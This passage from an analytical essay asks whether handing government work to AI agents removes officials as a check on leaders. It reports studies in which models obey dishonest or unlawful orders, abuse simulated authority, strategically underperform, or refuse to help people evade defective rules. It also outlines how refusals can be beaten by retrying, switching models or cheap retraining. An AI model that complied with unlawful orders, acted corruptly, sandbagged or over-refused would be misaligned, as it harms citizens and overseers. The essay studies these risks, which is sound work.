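These arguments apply most strongly to actions that need many people, such as mass arrests, and less to the most common attacks in Friesen and Riedl's data. Using regulations against independent media takes few officials, and a loyal majority in the legislature can pass a law with little help from officials, so AI would add less to a leader's power in these cases.

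### The refusal formula with AI steps

The first section's formula, (1 − p^(r+1))^n, assumed that each official decides independently. Copies of one AI model do not, because they share the same training. If they all receive the same order and judge it the same way, they all refuse or all obey. Suppose people carry out m of the steps and copies of one model carry out the rest. The order then succeeds with probability

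(1 − p^(r+1))^m × (1 − s)

p is each official's chance of refusing, r is the number of replacements available for each official, and s is the chance that the model refuses. The factor (1 − s) appears only once, however many steps the copies perform. The table shows the results for a ten-step order when p is 0.1.

| Who carries out the ten steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ten officials, without replacements | 0.35 |
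| Two officials, without replacements, and AI that never refuses | 0.81 |
| Two officials, without replacements, and copies of one model with a 0.1 chance of refusing | 0.73 |
| Two officials, with one replacement each, and AI that never refuses | 0.98 |
| Copies of one model with a 0.1 chance of refusing | 0.90 |

In this example, whose numbers are invented like the earlier ones, reducing the number of human steps from ten to two more than doubles the order's chance of success, even if the remaining officials are as willing to refuse as before. A model as scrupulous as the average official is also a much weaker check than ten such officials deciding separately, because ten copies of the model give the order only one chance to fail instead of ten.

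A collective refusal by copies of a model is easier to overcome than one by officials, since the leader can switch to another model or have someone retrain the first. The leader can also test in private whether a model will follow the order before using that model. Nixon had to ask Richardson to dismiss Cox to find out whether he would do it, which gave Richardson an order he could publicly refuse.

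The same model may also refuse a request once and accept it the next time, because its answers are somewhat random. Random refusals offer almost no protection. If each run refuses one time in ten, independently of the others, and the leader allows two retries at each step, a ten-step order succeeds 99 percent of the time. Refusals would have to persist through retries and rewording to check the leader.

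If a model refused an unlawful order 99 percent of the time, however it was worded, the order would succeed only 1 percent of the time. An office of ten people is unlikely to be so reliable. Using several models would also help. If ten unrelated models each handled one step and had a 0.1 chance of refusing, the order's chance of success would fall back to 0.35. The benefit would be smaller with real models, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

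### AI compared with a purge

For a leader, AI's greatest advantage over a purge is that it may avoid the loss of skill seen in Italian towns and at Venezuela's oil company. In the earlier calculation, a ten-step order had a 0.28 chance of success with loyalists who failed at one step in ten. With agents that never refused and failed, independently, at one step in fifty, the chance would be 0.82. A leader could then avoid the trade-off between loyalty and competence, at least for tasks that agents do well. But copies of a model share its mistakes. The tool at Veterans Affairs misjudged a thousand contracts in the same way, which a thousand human reviewers would be unlikely to do.

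A government can begin a purge quickly, as Turkey did when it published its first lists of names within weeks, but it then has to recruit and train replacements. Replacing officials with software is slower to begin, because an agency may need years to buy a system and connect it to old databases. Once the system works, though, the agency can add thousands of copies almost at once. Officials therefore have more time to object to automation than to a purge, but much less time to object to anything the finished system does.

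Purges also attract attention, because dismissed people sue and talk to reporters. Automation can attract less, because agencies can leave vacancies empty. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse 2026) reports an analysis of the posts vacated under the government's 2025 resignation offers. OPM disputed the findings but pointed out that, on the same figures, agencies had not replaced about 85 percent of those who left, which implies more than 110,000 unfilled posts. The departures were mainly a way of shrinking the government, and nothing suggests that agencies gave most of the work to AI. But a department that has already lost the people has a strong reason to automate, and it can do so without dismissing anyone for disloyalty.

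A government can partly reverse a purge by rehiring staff, as the Energy Department tried to do within days of firing nuclear weapons workers. Reversing automation would be harder after several years, because the posts would be gone and the former staff would have retired or forgotten the work. It would also be dangerous if a new president could make the administration obedient in an afternoon by changing the system's instructions, whereas a leader who inherits a predecessor's loyalists has to replace them first.

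### What the US government has automated

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to adopt AI faster. A year later the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were in operation or being piloted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies classified 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning they can affect a decision with legal or other serious consequences for a citizen. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) also found significant growth in federal AI contracts.

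The inventory does not measure how much official work AI does, because it counts a chatbot that thousands of people use every day the same as a small experiment. Time savings are a better guide. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will 2026) reports a State Department official's estimate, made in October 2026, that the department's chatbot saves employees about two hours a week on average. That is 5 percent of a 40-hour week, which is useful but far from enough to replace an employee.

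*'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported that nearly 200 AI agents were already running autonomously at the agency, which supplies the US armed forces. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what AI does, was "untenable" after staff and contract cuts. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, still favoured human checks. Rojas's reasoning shows that human checks can disappear to save money, even when no leader is trying to escape them.

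Agencies also have some freedom to decide which rules apply to them. In August 2026, OPM advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not need the stricter risk controls, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That may be sensible for software that checks whether an application is complete, but software that sorted answers to the loyalty question about the president's policies could have screened applicants' politics without a human reader. A court did not pause the question until that September.

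Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that agents are best suited to repetitive tasks with clear documentation and a consistent structure. Such tasks include processing forms, searching files, compiling evidence and drafting standard letters. Public administration research suggests that officials spend much more time on administration and coordination than on decisions that require judgement. Current agents could therefore do a large share of the work while people still made the decisions that matter most for checking leaders' power.

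But support work can also influence the decision. An agent that compiles evidence chooses what to include and how to present it, and the official who signs the decision may see nothing else. If a staff lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission had to rely on an agent instructed to find faults with a television station, the file might include every complaint against the station but leave out its explanations.

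Agents have improved quickly. In December 2025 Rozenshtein described them as working for up to 15 minutes at a time, and a year later they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Performance in government is harder to judge. Rystrøm and colleagues screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for features that public agencies need, such as realistic official tasks and measures of cost and fairness, and found no benchmark that had them all. An agency therefore cannot learn from these tests whether agents will treat citizens fairly and lawfully, though this does not show that agents fail at official work.

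### Slow adoption and the people who remain

Goldsmith is very sceptical that the US government could build a system like Rozenshtein's within three to five years. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that government adopts software slowly and clumsily, and wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. Rozenshtein conceded to Goldsmith that the complete version was unlikely in that time, but thought a government could start with decisions on individual cases. For instance, it could run every asylum application through a scoring model and adjust the threshold until almost nobody qualified. A leader could therefore weaken the check in one office without automating the whole government.

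Some steps will need people for longer. Rozenshtein expects courts to keep requiring a human lawyer to represent the government, so Emil Bove would still have needed someone to sign the motion in the Adams case. But a step is a check only if the person has time to judge each decision. An official who has to approve 1,000 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each and would rarely notice an unlawful one. The formula would count this official as a full step, although the chance of a refusal might be close to zero.

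Automation also creates new jobs whose holders can refuse to cooperate, because someone has to give AI agents access to databases, write their instructions and keep them running. Lebryk held such a job at the Treasury, where he controlled access to the payment systems. His case suggests that these people could matter a great deal, but that a leader with legal authority can replace them quickly because there are so few of them.

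### Logs in place of witnesses

An agency could keep a complete log of an AI agent's instructions and actions, which it can rarely do for conversations between officials. Investigators could then trace an abuse to whoever ordered it. In the 2019 census case, written records showed that a justification was contrived, and a saved request asking a chatbot to invent one would have been at least as damaging.

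This safeguard depends on agencies keeping the logs. The National Archives, which oversees federal records, advised in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) that using AI does not in itself create a federal record, and that agencies may destroy some AI records early. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that keep no records of their AI use in effect shield their decisions from oversight. Two senior House Democrats are also pressing for records of the president's own AI use, according to Dille (2026) in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*.

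Someone outside the agency also has to know that a log is worth reading. Whistleblowers have often provided the first tip and inspectors general have followed it up, but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could design government AI to alert Congress to abuses automatically. Such alerts would replace part of what whistleblowers do, if a president agreed to use the system or Congress made it a condition of funding.

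### Whether automation would entrench the bureaucracy

Trump's supporters have a different worry. The Washington Examiner agrees with him that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, but argues that automation is making it "unfireable". This could happen if career staff and contractors write their own priorities into software that a new appointee does not understand. The appointee could dismiss an official who applied an old rule, but would need a programmer to find that rule in the code and perhaps a new contract to change it.

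Old government software has outlasted many ministers, but language models take instructions in ordinary language, so an appointee with the right access could change their behaviour much more easily. Whether automation strengthens the bureaucracy or the president depends largely on who controls that access. Requiring each agency's career staff to approve changes could preserve some of their influence, while letting the White House change the instructions for every agency at once would give it more control than any purge has given a president.

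## Whether AI systems would refuse unlawful orders

A government that gives officials' work to AI loses the check that officials provided, unless the AI also refuses unlawful orders. The previous section's formula used one number for this, s, the chance that a model refuses an order. Researchers have mostly tested models that are now old or small, in tasks involving petty cheating, purchasing rules and simulated offices. Those models obeyed dishonest instructions more readily than people did, and many ignored a legal rule once a manager allowed it. A government can partly control s, because it chooses the supplier, negotiates the contract and can run some models itself.

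### People and models given the same instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of how people and an AI system respond to the same instructions. The researchers used a standard test of honesty, in which a participant sees ten die rolls in private and reports the results, earning one cent for each 1 reported, two for each 2, and so on up to six. They asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to report the rolls, then gave those instructions to 975 other people, who earned a bonus for following them, and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

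*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a dice test in which people and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 obeyed 93 percent of the time and people 42 percent. In a second test, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 obeyed 61 percent of the fully dishonest instructions and people 26 percent. Three other models were also tested on the dice task. Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent of the fully dishonest instructions, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 percent.

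If an order had to pass through three people who decided independently and obeyed as often as the dice participants did, it would succeed about 7 percent of the time (0.42³). If it had to pass through three copies of GPT-4 that always made the same decision, it would succeed 93 percent of the time. Real officials would probably obey more often than the participants did, because participants lost only a small bonus by refusing and officials could lose their careers.

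Köbis and colleagues then tested three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the dice is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting them "under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions to a model, or at the end of the user's own instructions. The warnings generally reduced cheating but seldom ended it. The flat prohibition worked best, especially at the end of the user's instructions. In a government, a leader who wanted the cheating would control those instructions and could leave the prohibition out.

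People were also less honest when they could give a vague order. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the dice themselves. When a machine reported for them and they could only set its dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent were honest. A minister could tell an agent to find as many licence violations as possible at one television station, without mentioning its news coverage. A human lawyer given that instruction might ask why the minister had picked that station.

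All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to models of late 2026.

### A legal rule and a manager's permission

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve newer models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. Each model chose a supplier of toner cartridges, and its standing instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the relevant environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the size of the fine, and the pressure from managers and colleagues, and ran each condition 25 times per model.

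Ten of the twelve models complied every time when the instructions stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine. Across all the wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5 percent for the worst model to 89.5 percent for the best. Some models treated a small, unlikely fine as a business cost. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent when the instructions mentioned one.

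Permission from superiors had a stronger effect. When the instructions included a manager's authorisation to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of cutting costs reduced compliance even in some models that had followed the rule most consistently. Deadlines had the strongest effect. When the fine was small, an urgent request brought every model down to 9 percent compliance or less. Okamoto and colleagues then told the models to follow all laws "regardless of user request", but only one, Qwen 3.5, returned to full compliance under the same pressure.

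The tests of managers' permission and the worst result for deadlines used a milder wording of the rule, which said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases. A human buyer might also have read that as optional. These results therefore show how models handle orders of doubtful legality rather than plainly unlawful ones. They are still relevant because leaders who expand their power mostly give orders that look lawful or at worst doubtful. The models in effect let a superior settle the legal question. German officials must also carry out an order that their superiors confirm, but they have to object first.

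In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning before recommending a supplier without the certificate. An inspector who read those answers would have found most of the violations.

Agents also break the law when nobody pressures them to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 harmless requests in areas such as data protection, discrimination and consumer protection, each of which an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55 percent of runs, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38 percent. Adding the text of the relevant EU law to Gemini's instructions made almost no difference.

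Those rates cover only the runs in which a model used the necessary tool. The researchers discarded the rest, which left only about 30 percent of runs in one category. This would have excluded any run in which a model refused to act, so the benchmark measures how carefully agents follow the law rather than how often they refuse. The results still bear on refusal, because an agent must notice that an order breaks a law before it can refuse for that reason.

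### Refusing to help people resist

AI that refuses to break rules may also refuse to help people resist an illegitimate government. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help with evading a rule, and checked samples by hand. Most of the rules had an obvious defect, such as coming from a body with no right to impose them or applying unfairly. The rest were sound rules, included for comparison. One request was written as if from a journalist under authoritarian censorship.

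The researchers gave these requests to 18 model versions from seven families. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests to evade a defective rule, and 59.6 percent of those where helping required no dangerous knowledge. They helped most often against an illegitimate authority, but only in 32.9 percent of those cases. The models often discussed whether the rule deserved obedience and then refused anyway.

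Results differed widely by developer. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped with 8 to 11 percent of the requests to evade defective rules. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, helped with 58 percent, but it also helped people evade a third of the sound rules, so it was more permissive in general rather than better at telling defective rules from sound ones.

Pattison and colleagues counted any answer without usable advice as a refusal, including one that referred the user to a lawyer. A developer could defend such cautious answers, since a model cannot check a user's story and another user with the same complaint may be lying.

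An agent's habit of deferring to rules protects a statute that limits a leader's power, but only until someone changes the statute. An agent that faithfully applied Brazil's environmental rules in 2018 would probably have applied Ricardo Salles's replacements just as faithfully in 2020.

### Misconduct that nobody ordered

AI officials might also abuse their positions without being ordered to. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave agents simulated government roles, such as the treasury, the central bank and parliament. They tested three sets of institutions, labelled communist, socialist and federal, though none represents a real country. A separate model judged 28,112 transcript segments. A run counted as corrupt if it contained at least one clear abuse of authority or exchange of favours.

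| Model | Corrupt runs, communist | Corrupt runs, socialist | Corrupt runs, federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that institutions matter more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt everywhere. The evidence is thin because, judging by the percentages, each combination had only about ten runs. The models also did worst under different templates, GPT-5 mini under the communist one and Claude under the federal one. But both did best under the socialist template, which spread authority and oversight most widely, so the idea deserves a larger test.

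Models can also hold back effort, as officials do when they shirk. Lichkovski and colleagues cite research showing that advanced models can strategically underperform on benchmarks. A model that underperformed this way on government work would be harder to detect than one that openly refused.

### Who decides whether a government's AI refuses

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and some publish the rules they want the models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have historically needed. It also directs Claude to judge legitimacy by whether the power is gained through a fair process, remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and is exercised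 openly.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users. Its 2025 versions rule out using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to weaken participation in civic life. The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how developers want models to behave, and models do not always behave that way. Anthropic also noted that its constitution covers its general models and does not fully fit some specialised ones, and a government may well be using a specialised model.

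A contract can add limits that the model itself does not enforce. It might forbid an agency to use a model for a certain purpose, but somebody has to notice a breach and be willing to sue.

A government that downloads an open model needs no contract with the developer beyond a licence, and can change the model's behaviour. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's service, which OpenAI could monitor, but nobody outside a government would see it retrain a model on its own computers.

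### Anthropic's refusal and the Defense Department

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was a test of what happens when an AI supplier refuses a government demand. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the department later used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance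 that existing law did not anticipate.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

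The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged its measures in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked them in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views, without first giving the company a chance to respond. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

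The appeals court in Washington reached a different result on September 25, in a case about the other statute. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the judges sided with the department by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

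In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

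The two restrictions at the centre of the dispute were weaker than either side's language suggests. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. Claude Gov's limited monitoring system could not block requests, and Anthropic could not see its results. If the department had signed the contract and then broken it, Anthropic would probably have learned of the breach only from a whistleblower or the press.

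The department also had a serious argument, because it had asked for lawful uses only. Anthropic was therefore refusing work that might have been legal, and Finer's objection to unelected officials applies at least as well to an unelected company. But a company doesn't owe the government obedience as an official does, and it can normally decline to sell. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. If the department had accepted, the elected government would have kept the decision about lawful uses without punishing the company.

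The punishment may matter more than the contract, because other suppliers saw it. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. A supplier that reads the ruling this way may train fewer refusals into the models it sells to the government, much as officials who see colleagues dismissed become less willing to object.

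### Law-following AI

Law-following AI means AI agents designed to refuse actions that break the law, even when their user orders them. A legal requirement to use such agents would depend less on each supplier's courage. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that clear rules on how the government buys, instructs and uses AI will be crucial to preventing its misuse. If the requirement worked, every copy of the system would refuse the same unlawful order, and a president could not get around the refusal by firing anyone.

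Whether an AI system refused an unlawful order would depend on whose interpretation of the law it followed. An executive order of February 2025 makes the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on federal employees in their official work. A government would presumably want its AI agents to accept the same interpretations, and an agent that did so would refuse almost nothing that the president's lawyers had approved. An agent that relied on its own interpretation could refuse more, but it would then be substituting its judgment for the president's, as critics accuse officials of doing, without having been elected, appointed or hired.

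O'Keefe accepts that law-following AI agents could still exploit gaps in the law, because loopholes are legal by definition. Such agents would also do little to stop a leader who changes the rules first, which is how executive aggrandizement usually works.

Wrongful refusals would be common even with an accurate system. Suppose an agency gives its agents a million instructions a year, of which 100 are unlawful, and the agents refuse 99 percent of the unlawful ones and 0.5 percent of the others. They would rightly refuse 99 instructions and wrongly refuse about 5,000. Staff would soon learn to override refusals without reading them. A similar problem with refusals arose on a small scale in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no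 sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. The government nevertheless cited the refusals repeatedly in court.

The German duty to object suggests a compromise. An agent that doubted an order's legality could state its objection and ask a named official to confirm the order in writing. It would refuse only if the act were recognisably a crime. Each mistaken objection would delay the order by a few minutes, and if the order were a deliberate abuse, there would be a written record of who confirmed it. As in Germany, though, a determined superior could still get most doubtful orders carried out.

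A leader could also look for a model that does not refuse. Suppose five suppliers offer models, and each model refuses a given unlawful order nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would carry it out is 1 − 0.9^5, about 41 percent. Hegseth pointed out that he had other suppliers, and a government with its own open model might not need any supplier. A rule requiring AI to follow the law would therefore have to bind the agencies that use it, whether they buy or build it.

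Building refusals into AI shifts power to whoever decides what it refuses. A developer that trained its model to refuse lawful immigration or welfare policies could obstruct an elected government far more effectively than any group of civil servants, because the model could refuse in every agency at once and officials might not be able to tell a policy choice from a technical fault. Katsas's opinion rests on a similar fear. Published rules reduce the danger only if someone outside the company can check that the model follows them.

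### Approval by Congress

To address several of these problems, O'Keefe proposes that the legislature judge particular AI systems before the government uses them. Congress would first list the most dangerous uses, which O'Keefe calls Protected Use Cases. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. The law would then prohibit AI in those areas unless Congress had approved the specific system. Testing and development would need no further approval, and neither would narrow AI systems that are unlikely to displace many officials.

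To use any other system in a protected area, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the model, its safeguards, its test results, who may operate it, for what purposes, and which later changes are allowed. Congress could amend the proposal, set an expiry date or require regular reports, and would then vote on it as an ordinary bill. Federal employees who deliberately used an unapproved system, and suppliers who deliberately helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties.

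O'Keefe compares congressional review of AI systems to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. Senators can question a nominee for attorney general without trying to list every quality the job requires. Congress could likewise examine whether a particular system has good judgement in unclear cases, which no statute could define in advance. O'Keefe's example is a system that combines the government's data on everyone, looks for crimes and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it against opponents while ignoring allies, and each prosecution might look justified on its own.

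Prior approval would also help guard against a developer's hidden influence, since the company would have to show its system to legislators as well as to the agency buying it. A leader would also need approval to switch to a more obedient model in a protected area. A leader willing to break the law could still make the switch, but some official would have to install the system knowing that doing so was a crime.

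The main objection is that Congress is slow, polarised and short of technical staff. A minority might block useful systems for partisan reasons, and agencies could be stuck with old software while they waited for a vote. O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office of experts, split between majority and minority staff, and suggests approving routine updates in advance. These measures would help with expertise but do little about gridlock. O'Keefe thinks an automated executive without stronger oversight would be worse. Many ordinary agency tasks would also stay outside the scheme.

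The law creating the scheme would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and presidents rarely accept such limits willingly. Once it was in force, the president would need a majority in Congress to use a new system in a protected area, whereas today Congress must pass a law to stop one. That protection would be weakest when the president's party firmly controlled Congress, because loyal legislators could approve whatever the president sent them. In Friesen and Riedl's data, officials also resisted least often when the ruling party dominated the legislature.
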